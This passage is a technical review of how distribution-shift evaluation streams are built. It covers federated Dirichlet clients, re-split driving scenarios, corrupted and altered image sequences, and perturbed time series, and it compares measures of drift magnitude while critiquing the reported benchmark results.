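The weight w(t) lies between 0 and 1 and follows one of four schedules, such as a steady rise or repeated jumps. In the label-shift tests, every client starts with equal class proportions and has its own endpoint, drawn separately from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1. If a client has ten classes and its endpoint is 80% dogs and 20% ships, then at w = 0.5 its data are 45% dogs, 15% ships and 5% each of the other eight classes.

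Across many clients, the changes largely cancel out. With 100 clients, the average endpoint has about 10% of each class, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. An evaluator looking only at the pooled data would see almost no shift, even though individual clients changed drastically.

In the formula, each client has its own endpoint but all clients share the same w(t), so they all change at the same times unless the evaluator draws the random schedule separately for each one. With a shared schedule, the streams cover only part of what Jothimurugesan and colleagues mean by distributed drift. Giving each client its own w_c(t) would cover the rest.

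For label shift, Park and colleagues use two image collections, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200), and LAMA, a set of factual statements for testing language models. For covariate shift they use CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which are corrupted image collections like ImageNet-C. Each client has one type of corruption, such as blur, and its severity changes over time. The formula fits these streams only loosely. Halfway between clean and severely blurred, the formula would give a batch of half clean and half severely blurred images, whereas changing the severity makes every image moderately blurred. There are 19 corruption types for 100 clients, so many clients must share a type.

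The image tests have 100 clients and the LAMA test has five. The table below shows the reported accuracies averaged over the four schedules. The "best fixed rate" column gives the same system's accuracy with the best of the three constant learning rates that Park and colleagues tried.

| Data | Shift | Fed-ADE | Best fixed rate | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Label | 88.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
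| CIFAR-10 | Label | 73.1% | 71.2% | 70.7% |
| LAMA | Label | 96.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Covariate | 65.1% | 64.1% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Covariate | 46.5% | 44.5% | 35.3% |

Fed-ADE has the highest average on every dataset. Under covariate shift it leads the other methods by 11 to 19 points, but a well-chosen fixed rate achieves most of that lead, so the adaptive learning rate accounts for only one or two points of it. On CIFAR-10 with abrupt, regular jumps, the lowest fixed rate scored 72.8% and Fed-ADE 72.2%. That difference is well within the reported variation, but it doesn't support Park and colleagues' statement that Fed-ADE is the most accurate in all settings. A badly chosen fixed rate can greatly reduce accuracy, and the highest one averaged about 25% on LAMA.

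The results don't include a frozen model, so they can't show whether adapting helped. This matters especially for label shift, because a client whose data are 80% dogs may have an easier task than one with ten equally common classes.

Pretraining affects the results too. When Park and colleagues pretrained the CIFAR-10 model on unequal class proportions, Fed-ADE's average fell from 73.1% to between 67% and 68%. This variation is larger than Fed-ADE's lead over the best other method on that dataset, though they call it minor.

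CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images. Dividing them among 100 clients and 100 steps without repeats would leave six images per batch, so the streams almost certainly reuse images. A model may then do better on later batches partly because it has already adapted to the same images.

### Re-splitting one corpus by a chosen property

An evaluator can also create groups from a property of the examples. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 45,000 traffic scenarios recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. The models use road users' recent movements and a map to predict where those users will go next.

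The method has two parts. A characterisation function c turns each scenario s into a number or a list of numbers, e = c(s). A splitting function f then uses e, compared with the rest of the corpus, to mark the scenario as "seen" (available for training and validation) or "unseen" (kept for testing). Changing c changes the kind of shift, and changing f changes how the evaluator selects the held-out scenarios. Navarro and colleagues make three such splits, each with about 15% of the scenarios unseen:

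- BackgroundAgents counts the road users that human annotators had not marked as affecting the recording car's behaviour. It holds out the scenarios with the most of them and then deletes them from the scene.
- EgoSafeShift scores how much danger the car has to anticipate and holds out the highest scores.
- Environments turns each road map into a graph, sorts the graphs into ten clusters, and holds out the clusters that stand most clearly apart.

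They trained four established models and a simple one that sees only the car's own past movement. For comparison, they also trained all five on a random split. The next table gives the average change from seen to unseen scenarios. Position error is the distance between the car's true final position and the closest of six predictions. A collision means a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's real path.

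| Split | Change in position error | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | −5.4% |

Which split looks hardest depends on the measure. BackgroundAgents causes the largest rise in position error, while only EgoSafeShift raises the collision rate. The Environments result is the most informative about what the models learned. Its unseen roads are mostly long, straight corridors that seem easy to drive, and the simple model's position error fell by 4.6%. The errors of the four established models rose by 8% to 37%, probably because the layouts were unfamiliar and not because the driving was harder.

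The induced shift is not the only difference between re-splits of one corpus, although Navarro and colleagues argue that it is. They trained each model once per split, so the results also reflect random variation between training runs. BackgroundAgents changes two things at once, since it selects unusual scenes and then alters them. Deleting the background road users removes much of the scenes' density, although the appendix describes the test as exposing models to densely populated scenes.

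Properties of real scenes are also correlated. Two independent selections of 15% of scenarios would share about 8% of their combined scenarios. The unseen sets of BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift share only 1%, which suggests that scenes with many irrelevant road users are rarely dangerous. Holding out one kind of scene therefore makes the other kind more common in training and rarer in the test set.

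Each split gives one seen set and one unseen set, so it supports a before-and-after comparison but not a sequence. For EgoSafeShift, an evaluator could build a sequence by sorting the roughly 6,750 unseen scenarios by increasing danger score and dividing them into ten batches of about 675. The model would then face steadily more dangerous traffic, and the evaluator could measure how quickly it adapts and when its updates start to do harm. Returning to ordinary traffic at the end would test for forgetting. For environments, the evaluator would also have to choose an order, because clusters of road maps have no natural one. In either case the drift would be artificial, because the scenarios come from unrelated places and times.

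### Natural or artificial groups?

Natural groups are more realistic because they differ in several ways at once, as real groups do after deployment. A new hospital may have different scanners, patients and diagnostic habits. A Dirichlet client with mostly dog pictures has dogs from the whole collection, whereas a real dog owner's phone would hold hundreds of pictures of the same dog in the same kitchen. Success on Dirichlet clients is therefore weak evidence that a model will work for real users, even when the label proportions match.

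The same bundling makes natural groups hard to control. If accuracy falls at a new hospital, the evaluator can't tell which difference caused it without further work. Matching the sites on one property helps, as Burgon and colleagues did with disease prevalence, but it discards data and handles only recorded differences. With artificial clients, the evaluator can change the label proportions alone, or give a hundred clients the same endpoint and vary only when they reach it.

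An exact test is easy to repeat with either kind, provided the researchers publish which examples went into which batch. Repeating it on new groups is easier with Dirichlet clients, because researchers can draw another hundred in seconds and check whether a two-point advantage holds. Zhang and colleagues could reshuffle their 347 writers between training and testing, but they would have to collect more handwriting to test the method on new people.

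Artificial clients and natural groups work best together. Artificial clients take little effort to create, so the evaluator can use them to find out which changes break a model and how large those changes have to be. The evaluator can then fix the method's settings and run it once on natural groups that were not used to choose them. If the model passes the artificial tests but fails on the natural groups, the most likely reason is a difference between real groups that the artificial clients did not reproduce.

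## How is a sequence built by altering the data?

An evaluator who has neither dates nor natural groups can still create a sequence by changing the examples themselves, for instance by blurring photographs or adding noise to a temperature record. Let T_t be the change to the inputs at step t and g_t the change to the labels. Each batch then holds pairs

(T_t(X), g_t(Y))

where (X,Y) comes from the original dataset. Most tests leave the labels alone, so g_t(Y) = Y.

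### Corruptions with numbered levels

Much of the later work follows the pattern of ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to the same 50,000 photographs at five levels of strength. They wanted to test fixed models, so the 75 altered copies of the set had no order. From about 2022, researchers testing adaptation made a sequence by joining the strongest version of each corruption. The model works through 750,000 images and keeps its updates from one corruption to the next.

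Reusing the same photographs makes small effects easier to measure. Suppose a corruption turns 100 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right among 1,000 photographs, so accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. The standard error of that drop is about 1.1 percentage points. It would be about 1.9 if the clean and corrupted sets contained different photographs. But an adaptive model sees every photograph 15 times and may benefit from the repeats.

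The five levels are nominal severities, so level 3 of one corruption may not be as severe as level 3 of another. At level 3, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, while the brightness corruption adds 0.3 to the brightness of each pixel. These two numbers can't be compared directly, and the corruptions' effects on a model also differ greatly. AlexNet, an early image classifier, has an average error of about 89% over the five levels of noise but only 56% over the five levels of brightness.

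Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each model's error on a corruption by AlexNet's error before averaging. This adjusts the score but not the images, so a stream that moves from level 3 brightness to level 3 noise still becomes much harder. Press and colleagues later built Continually Changing Corruptions, which uses a model's accuracy to set severity instead.

### Six building blocks

In Seq-to-Final, Ji and colleagues vary the kind of change as well as its strength. They define six alterations and, following research by Yoonho Lee and colleagues, expect each to stress a particular part of a neural network.

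| Alteration | What one step does | Where the network should need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Adds a random whole number from −3 to +2 to each colour value | Layers near the input |
| Rotation | Turns every image 30° anticlockwise | Layers near the input |
| Red tint | Adds 30 to the red value of every pixel | Layers near the input |
| Label flip | Replaces label Y with 9 − Y | The output layer |
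| Label-dependent rotation | Turns some classes 30° clockwise and the others 30° anticlockwise | Much of the network |
| Sub-population change | Adds a new type of object to each class, or swaps one type for another | Much of the network |

Noise, rotation and tint are covariate shifts because they change the images but not their correct labels. The label flip is a concept shift. On CIFAR-10, it replaces each label Y with 9 − Y, so planes (class 0) swap with trucks (class 9). All the classes stay equally common, so there is no label shift. Applying the same flip twice would restore the original labels, so the code alternates it with (Y + 2) mod 10.

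The last two alterations change P(X|Y), what the images in each class look like. To shift sub-populations, Ji and colleagues use CIFAR-100, which groups 100 narrow classes into 20 broad ones. One broad class, labeled "vehicle" throughout, starts with bicycles and motorcycles, and later steps bring in pick-up trucks, buses and trains.

Altering images can introduce unintended clues to their labels. Turning a square photograph by 30° cuts off its corners and leaves black gaps. In the label-dependent version, the gaps slant one way for some classes and the other way for the rest. Ji and colleagues point out that this makes the classes easier to tell apart. A model could therefore gain accuracy by using the corners instead of the object.

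The pixel noise that Ji and colleagues add is barely visible. Its standard deviation is about 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255, less than 1% of the range, compared with 18% for ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at level 3. They kept it weak because strong noise can make images impossible to classify even for a model with plenty of training data, and no method could adapt to that. As a result, their noise step hardly shifts the data distribution.

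### Five sequences with a fixed supply of data

From these blocks, Ji and colleagues build five sequences, each with a starting distribution and three changes:

- noise, then label flip, then rotation
- rotation, then noise, then label flip
- three label-dependent rotations, ending at 90°
- three red tints, ending 90 above the original red value
- three sub-population changes, after which none of the original types remain.

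The four steps hold 6,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 4,000 images, with a fifth of each set aside for validation. The final 4,000 are too few to train a good model, so a method must also use the earlier steps. The oracle trains on 20,000 images from the final distribution, as many as the whole sequence contains. Its lead over the other methods therefore comes from having more relevant data rather than more images.

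Ji and colleagues also built rotation sequences of two to eight steps, each again with 20,000 images in total. The final step always has 4,000 images, and the earlier steps share the other 16,000. If each added step brought more data, longer sequences might look easier simply because the models had trained on more images.

Because the total is held constant, a longer sequence spreads the 16,000 earlier images over more distant angles, whereas in the two-step sequence they are all 30° away from the final ones. The final angle also changes, from 30° with two steps to 210° with eight. Training on the earlier steps and then fine-tuning (continuing to train) on the last gave 62% accuracy with two steps and 57% with eight. That drop could come from the length of the sequence, the smaller number of similar images or the different final angle. The angle clearly matters, because the oracle's accuracy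 rose from 69% with three steps to 74% with four, where the images have turned by 90° and fill the frame again.

### The same images, a different last adjustment

The first two sequences contain the same three alterations in different orders. This is what happens to a photograph of a plane, which starts as class 0:

| Step | Noise, flip, rotation | Rotation, noise, flip |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Original image, label 0 | Original image, label 0 |
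| 1 | Noisy, label 0 | Turned, label 0 |
| 2 | Noisy, label 9 | Turned and noisy, label 0 |
| 3 | Noisy and turned, label 9 | Turned and noisy, label 9 |

Both orders end with the same image and label, apart from trivial differences in the noise. In the first order, a model that has adapted to the earlier change already labels planes as 9 and must learn to recognise them when turned. In the second, such a model already recognises turned planes and only needs to change their label.

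The second adjustment is very simple. Suppose the network turns an image x into a list of features h(x), and its output layer gives class k the score

z_k = w_k · h(x)

Swapping the weights w_k and w_(9−k) for every class gives class 9 the score that class 0 used to have, and likewise for the other pairs. The network is then exactly as accurate under the new labels as it was under the old ones, with h unchanged. Swapping weights cannot correct for the rotation, because rotating the image changes h(x).

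The results fit this account. In both orders, training only on the final 4,000 images gives 54% accuracy and the oracle reaches 66%. A method that retrains the output layer first and then the whole network reaches 64% when the flip comes last but only 58% when the rotation does.

Pooling all the data, without special attention to the last step, gave 51% when the rotation came last and 19% when the flip did. When the flip comes last, the pooled data contain 10,000 rotated images with old labels and 4,000 with new ones, so the model mostly learns the old labels. When the rotation comes last, every rotated image has a new label, so a model can use the rotation as a sign that the new rule applies. Ji and colleagues suspect that large networks do something like this. The four residual networks, the largest in the study, averaged 57% on pooled data, compared with 42% for the four simplest.

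### Does it help to know the order?

Ji and colleagues compared 16 methods, applying each to up to 12 convolutional networks of different sizes. Every method receives labels at every step and is scored only on its accuracy at the final step, so the comparison doesn't measure forgetting. Three methods train on data pooled from all the steps. Six train on the pooled earlier steps and then adapt to the last one. The other seven use the order of the steps, for example by fine-tuning on each step in turn, or by fitting a joint model that has separate weights for each step but keeps the weights of neighbouring steps similar.

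The table gives average accuracy for one or two methods of each type, along with results on the yearbook portraits.

| Sequence | Final step only | All steps pooled | Pooled, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned step by step | Joint model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, flip, rotation | 54% | 51% | 58% | 59% | 57% | 66% |
| Rotation, noise, flip | 54% | 19% | 61% | 61% | 58% | 66% |
| Label-dependent rotations | 59% | 57% | 63% | 63% | 62% | 72% |
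| Red tints | 55% | 65% | 67% | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Sub-population changes | 40% | 48% | 51% | 53% | 47% | 55% |
| Yearbook portraits | 82% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 65% | – |

Ji and colleagues conclude that methods that use the order of the steps offered no improvement, and on the artificial sequences that is true on average. Fine-tuning step by step was never more than two points better than pooling the earlier steps and fine-tuning once, and they treat differences of that size as ties.

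But the order can matter a great deal for a small model, which the average hides. On the sub-population sequence, the four simplest networks averaged 40% with pooling and fine-tuning but 49% with fine-tuning step by step, slightly above their oracle's 48%. The eight larger networks did about two points worse when trained step by step.

Some of the other averages also need careful interpretation. Side-tuning, which freezes the network and trains small added layers, averages 49% on sub-populations across all 12 networks. The 55% average that appears to match the oracle covers only the eight larger networks.

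### Altering a time series

A forecasting model predicts the next values of a series from recent ones. *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting* (Grover and Etemad, 2025) introduced TTFBench, a collection of thousands of series with shifts of different types and intensities. Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026) used it in *DBCM* because they thought the mild shifts in standard datasets might understate the value of adaptation. Only the test period changes, not the training or validation data.

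TTFBench injects four kinds of change into a series. Piecewise polynomial trends make the series drift along a curve that changes shape at certain points. Seasonal components add regular waves. Regime changes switch the series abruptly from one pattern to another. Gaussian noise adds random scatter.

Altering a series also alters the future values that the model has to predict. A model can learn to follow a trend or a wave, but it cannot predict fresh noise. If y is the future value, ŷ the forecast and ε independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error is

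E[(y + ε − ŷ)²] = E[(y − ŷ)²] + σ²

Even perfect adaptation would leave the σ² behind, so the rise in a frozen model's error overstates what an adaptive model could recover.

Jeon and colleagues' proposed method, DBCM, keeps the forecasting model frozen and learns small corrections to its inputs and outputs. They compared it with two earlier methods of this type, TAFAS and PETSA, on six datasets of exchange rates, weather and electricity-transformer readings, predicting 96 to 720 time steps ahead. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

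| Forecasting model | Test data | Frozen | TAFAS | PETSA | DBCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | Original | 0.3687 | 0.3531 | 0.3556 | 0.3444 |
| iTransformer | TTFBench | 0.4097 | 0.3895 | 0.3992 | 0.3946 |
| DLinear | Original | 0.3655 | 0.3509 | 0.3505 | 0.3389 |
| DLinear | TTFBench | 0.4068 | 0.3885 | 0.3961 | 0.3825 |
| FreTS | Original | 0.3585 | 0.3436 | 0.3503 | 0.3343 |
| FreTS | TTFBench | 0.3999 | 0.3917 | 0.3905 | 0.3782 |

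The alterations raised the frozen models' errors by about 11%. DBCM reduced those errors by 3.7% to 6.0%, compared with 6.6% to 7.3% on the original data. Adaptation therefore looked less useful on the harsher test, perhaps partly because of unpredictable noise.

The size of the shift in TTFBench also varied widely between datasets. The frozen iTransformer's error rose by 27% on weather and 23% on exchange rates, but by only about 1% on two of the four electricity datasets.

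With iTransformer, DBCM did better than TAFAS on most of the 24 combinations of dataset and forecasting distance. TAFAS still had a lower average error because of one combination, exchange rates 720 steps ahead, where its error was 0.9046 and DBCM's was 1.1206. Jeon and colleagues used a single version of TTFBench, generated with one random seed. Another seed would produce different trends and regime changes, which might well reverse the ranking, so an evaluator should repeat the test with several seeds.

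There are other reasons to be cautious about small differences between forecasting methods. Grover and Etemad report that their method, DynaTTA, consistently improves performance, but in Jeon and colleagues' tests on the original data, it raised iTransformer's average error from 0.3687 to 0.4977. However, Jeon and colleagues took DynaTTA's settings from another paper and had trouble reproducing results with the official code. *Training on the Future* (2026), an audit of four adaptation methods including DynaTTA and PETSA, found that these methods beat simple corrections computed from a formula in only one case. Differences in how the underlying forecasting model was trained changed its error by up to a factor of 25. DBCM's lead of a few per cent would mean more if the comparison included one of these simple corrections.

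### Do altered data resemble deployment?

The main objection to all these tests is that real data rarely change this way. School portraits don't gradually rotate until they are upside down, and hospitals don't swap the names of diseases overnight. Real changes also often occur together, as in the yearbook portraits, where lighting and backgrounds changed along with hairstyles. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) notes that policy changes and economic shocks can shift both the level and the volatility of financial series. A model that handles each change separately may fail when they occur together.

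The usual reply is that only altered data come with a known cause and a known size of change. In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts*, Özdemir, Gastinger and colleagues (2026) make this case for models that predict future links between people, places or organisations. They argue that real benchmark datasets give limited insight into how well such models withstand a shift, so they generate artificial ones instead. This control also makes it possible to compare the two orders of noise, flip and rotation. The final images, labels and sample sizes are the same, so the order must explain why pooled training scored 51% in one case and 19% in the other. No archive of portraits could supply that comparison. However, the evaluator knows only the setting of the alteration, which may not describe everything that changed, as the black corners show.

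Ji and colleagues tested the objection by running the same 16 methods on the portraits, with each decade as a step. They think the results support their artificial sequences, because some methods that ignore the order were again among the best. Retraining the output layer first and then the whole network scored 93%, as did invariant risk minimisation, which pools all the decades and looks for features that predict the label equally well in each.

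But fine-tuning step by step did best on the portraits, at 94%. It beat the pooled method on ten of the 12 networks and tied on the other two. Its five-point lead in the table falls to about two and a half points without one network, on which the pooled method failed and scored 51%. Tuning may explain some of the remaining lead. The two approaches are essentially the same on the two-step rotation sequence, but the step-by-step version has more settings to tune and scored a point higher there. The portraits are therefore only weak evidence that knowing the order helps with real change.

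The artificial tests failed more clearly with the joint model, because their results gave no reason to expect its low score on the portraits. The joint model came within four points of pooling and fine-tuning on all five artificial sequences, but it scored 65% on the portraits, where ignoring the earlier decades gave 82%. Five of the 12 networks ended at 51%, about the same as guessing.

Copying the alteration from real records would make it more realistic without giving up control. A hospital with a few hundred films from a new scanner could measure how their contrast and sharpness differ from those of the old films, then apply the same differences to its whole archive in steps. The evaluator would know what had changed, and the size of the change would match a real one. The altered films would still lack any difference that the hospital had not measured.

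## How is the distance between two batches measured?

A hospital that copies the difference between two scanners onto its archive has to check that the altered films have moved as far as the real ones did. For that it needs a number for the difference between two batches. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call this number the drift magnitude and define it as the distance between the distributions at times t and u:

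Magnitude(t,u) = D(t,u)

The distance function D is left open because the right one may vary between applications. The choice can change which of two shifts counts as larger. Suppose one class grows from 50% to 55% of a dataset, and a new class grows from 0% to 1% of another. The first shift is five times as large as the second by total variation, but half as large by Hellinger distance.

### Comparing two lists of proportions

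Label proportions are the easiest thing to compare. Let p_k and q_k be the shares of class k under distributions P and Q. Four common measures need nothing else:

Total variation: TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

Hellinger: H(P,Q) = √(1 − Σ_k √(p_k q_k))

Kullback-Leibler: KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

Jensen-Shannon: JS(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Total variation is the smallest share of examples that would need new labels to turn one set of class proportions, P, into the other, Q. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the proportions, which makes it more sensitive to rare classes. KL divergence is the average extra log-loss from forecasting with Q when the data come from P. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both P and Q with their midpoint.

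If a batch has two equally common classes, P = (0.5, 0.5), and a later one has Q = (0.9, 0.1), the total variation distance between them is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.40. The Hellinger distance is √(1 − √0.45 − √0.05) = 0.325. KL from P to Q is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but from Q to P it is 0.368. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL from P to the midpoint (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.087, and the KL from Q to the midpoint, which is 0.116, giving 0.102 nats. The table also covers the case where the second class vanishes.

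| Measure | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Hellinger | 0.325 | 0.541 | 1 |
| KL, first to second | 0.511 | infinite | none |
| KL, second to first | 0.368 | 0.693 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.102 | 0.216 | 0.693 |

KL becomes infinite because it contains the term 0.5 ln(0.5/0). Small batches often produce such zeros. With ten equally common classes, about 31% of batches of 32 examples lack at least one class. The usual fix is to replace each zero with a small floor, but then the floor's size largely determines the result. In the example, a floor of 1% gives a KL of 1.61 and a floor of 0.01% gives 3.91.

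Webb and colleagues mention KL as a possible choice for D but argue for a metric. A metric is never negative, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to B is never longer than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. Total variation and Hellinger distance are both metrics, and Webb and colleagues used Hellinger. Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric but violates the triangle inequality, although its square root is a metric. For example, the divergence between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.693, but the divergences from each of them to (0.5, 0.5) add up to only 0.432.

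The case for symmetry is weaker than the other two. Webb and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which properties a drift measure should have, and the direction can matter for a deployed model. KL from new to old is infinite when a class appears for the first time, and KL from old to new is infinite when a class disappears. Only the first change gives the model a class it has never trained on. A metric is still the safer choice for a number that describes only the data and that an evaluator may want to add up along a sequence.

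### Comparing batches of points

Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so a batch has no ready-made proportions to compare. Suppose every film from the old scanner has an average brightness of 0.50 and every film from the new one 0.51. The batches have no value in common, so total variation and Hellinger distance are both 1 and KL is infinite. All three values would stay the same if the new films had a brightness of 0.90. Sorting brightness into bins avoids this problem, but the result then depends on where the bin edges are.

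The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far the values have moved. It treats one batch as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to reshape it into the other:

W_p(P,Q) = (min_T Σ_ij T_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖^p)^(1/p)

Here T_ij is the mass that moves from point x_i to point y_j. The mass leaving each of the n points in the first batch must total 1/n, and the mass arriving at each of the m points in the second batch must total 1/m. In the brightness example, the distance is 0.01 for the first scanner and 0.40 for the second.

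The evaluator has to supply the distance between individual points. This is straightforward for brightness but awkward for classes, since somebody must decide whether a dog is closer to a cat than to a truck. If every two different classes are one unit apart, W_1 reduces to total variation. W_2 squares the individual distances, so a few outliers can dominate it. If one film in a hundred moves by 10 units and the rest stay put, W_1 is 0.1 but W_2 is 1.0. The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since matching 4,000 images with 5,000 others involves 20 million pairs.

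Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the matching. It uses a kernel k(x,y), a function that is large when two points are similar, and compares the similarity of pairs within each batch with that of pairs drawn from both:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. If the two distributions are the same, the three terms cancel. A common kernel is exp(−‖x−y‖²/2s²), where the bandwidth s sets how close two points must be to count as similar. If all of one batch sits at 0 and all of the other at 1, the MMD is 0.89 with s = 1 and 0.10 with s = 10. If an evaluator picks a new bandwidth for every pair of batches, differences in MMD can therefore come from the bandwidth as well as the data. On real data, the MMD is close to zero when the bandwidth is far too small, because almost all pairs of points count as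 dissimilar, and when it is far too large, because almost all count as similar.

The remaining approach is to train a classifier to tell the batches apart. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, uses it to compare calm and crisis periods in share prices. If a is the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two batches), the distance is

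D_class = max(0, 2a − 1)

The classifier distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 if it separates the batches perfectly. In the example with two classes, the best rule assigns examples of the first class to the later batch and examples of the second to the earlier one. It is right 90% of the time on the later batch and 50% on the earlier, or 70% on average, so the distance is 0.40, the same as total variation. The classifier distance is the part of total variation that the chosen family of classifiers can detect, so its true value never exceeds total variation.

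Poudel's formal definition of the distance is the most that the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from one batch to the other. The estimate above considers only single classifiers, so it can be smaller than the defined distance. Accuracy also has to be measured on examples outside the classifier's training set, because a flexible network can memorise which batch each training example came from. The result depends heavily on the classifier. A linear one may miss a change in texture, while a large network may separate two hospitals' films perfectly by a logo in the corner.

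### Which distribution, and in what space?

Two batches can be far apart in one respect and identical in another. In *Understanding Concept Drift*, Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017) compared satellite images of French farmland from May and November 2013. They sorted every measurement into five bins and computed the total variation distance between the two months for four distributions. The distance was 0.68 for the inputs, P(X), 0.76 for the inputs within each type of land use, P(X|Y), 0.48 for the labels given the inputs, P(Y|X), and 0.00 for the labels, P(Y), because the land-use map covered the whole year.

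The last of these figures averages over inputs x, giving more weight to the common ones:

D(Y|X) = Σ_x ½[P_t(x) + P_u(x)] · TV(P_t(Y|x), P_u(Y|x))

The weights affect the measured distance. In a 2015 experiment, Webb and colleagues used artificial data with 243 possible combinations of input values and averaged the change in P(Y|X) over them equally. A combination that makes up 30% of the data would contribute 1/243 to that distance when its label changes. With the weighted formula, it would contribute 0.30, which is closer to the share of examples affected.

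A pure covariate shift can change P(X) without changing P(Y), so Webb and colleagues' explanation of the 0.48, that P(Y|X) must change whenever P(X) changes and P(Y) does not, isn't true in general. The evaluator therefore needs to measure P(Y|X) directly to know whether a concept shift has occurred, which requires labels from both batches.

To compare images, the evaluator also has to choose a space to represent them in. Using raw pixels requires no model, but shifting the whole picture by a few pixels can change the distance more than replacing a small tumour with healthy tissue. Principal component analysis reduces the pixels to the combinations that vary most across the images. Ji and colleagues chose it because it makes matching more practical and keeps the distance independent of any particular classifier. However, the combinations that vary most may not be the ones that distinguish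 the classes.

Features from inside a trained network usually correspond better to the contents of a picture. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard score for computer-generated images, uses the features of a network called Inception v3. It treats the features of each batch as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and computes a squared W_2 distance from those alone:

FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2))

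Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two batches with the same mean and covariance get a distance of zero even if their features differ in other ways. The distance will also be small for a change of colour if the network learned to ignore colour, even if colour matters in the new task.

Predictions are the most compressed space, with one number per class. They take little storage and are closely related to the task, but changes can cancel out. If half of the pneumonia films start to look healthy and an equal number of healthy films start to look like pneumonia, the average prediction stays the same. If an adaptive model updates between two batches, its features and predictions can also differ even though the data have not changed. Computing both batches' outputs with the frozen model avoids this problem.

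### Why distances grow with the number of features

Total variation and Hellinger distance never decrease when the evaluator includes more features. Webb and colleagues prove this for total variation. The probability of x is the sum of P(x,z) over all values z of the extra feature, so when the evaluator ignores z, increases in P(x,z) for some values of z can cancel decreases for others. Total variation on the full data counts all of these changes.

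For d independent features that each have a Hellinger distance of H_1, the combined distance H_d follows from

1 − H_d² = (1 − H_1²)^d

Suppose each feature is a yes-or-no property whose frequency rises from 50% to 55%. The Hellinger distance is 0.035 for one feature, 0.34 for 100 and 0.85 for 1,000. If the frequency rises to 60%, the distance with 1,000 features is 0.997, and at 70% it rounds to 1.000. These distances are correct, since a thousand small differences do make two batches easy to tell apart, but they are too close together to distinguish a moderate shift from a severe one. Webb and colleagues warn about this problem in data with many dimensions.

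Their remedy is to measure features one at a time and in pairs. In records of the Australian electricity market, these measurements showed that a jump in drift in May 1997 came mainly from three of the five variables. Those three had been constant until trade between the states began. Measuring features one at a time can miss changes in how they relate to each other. If two yes-or-no properties always match in one batch and never match in the next, each may still be "yes" half the time in both. The total variation is then zero for each property and 1 for the pair. The satellite data contain a milder case, where indices of vegetation and water changed little separately but a great deal in combination with other measurements.

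### Fed-ADE's two signals

In Fed-ADE, Park and colleagues measure the change between consecutive batches from the model's outputs. Let q_t be the average of the predicted probabilities over batch t. Let z_t be the average of the feature vectors, after the method scales each vector to length 1. The two signals are

S_unc = 1 − cos(q_{t−1}, q_t)

S_rep = ½[1 − cos(z_{t−1}, z_t)]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the average prediction moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), Fed-ADE's first signal is 0.219. Fed-ADE averages its two signals to get S_t, which lies between 0 and 1, and sets the learning rate to η_min + (η_max − η_min)S_t.

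With the cosine signals, each client only has to store the previous batch's averages, and a missing class doesn't produce infinite values. On CIFAR-10 with label shift, accuracy averaged over the four schedules was 73.1% with the cosine signals, 69.0% with Wasserstein distance and 62.0% with KL divergence. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to Wasserstein distance and KL divergence being unstable on small, noisy batches. However, their experiment tests which signal sets a learning rate best, and a poor measure of distance could still do that well.

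The cosine signals measure gradual change poorly because, for small movements, they shrink with the square of the distance. Suppose the average prediction goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) in ten equal steps. The total variations of the steps add up to 0.40, the same as for a single jump, but the first signal adds up to only 0.023, about a tenth of its value for a single jump. Park and colleagues state a theorem that the sum of this signal tracks the total absolute change in the proportions (twice the total variation) up to an error that depends on calibration. In this example, even with perfect calibration, that change is 0.80 while the signal adds up to 0.023. Their proof establishes only that the signal is no larger than the change, so the signal can be far smaller.

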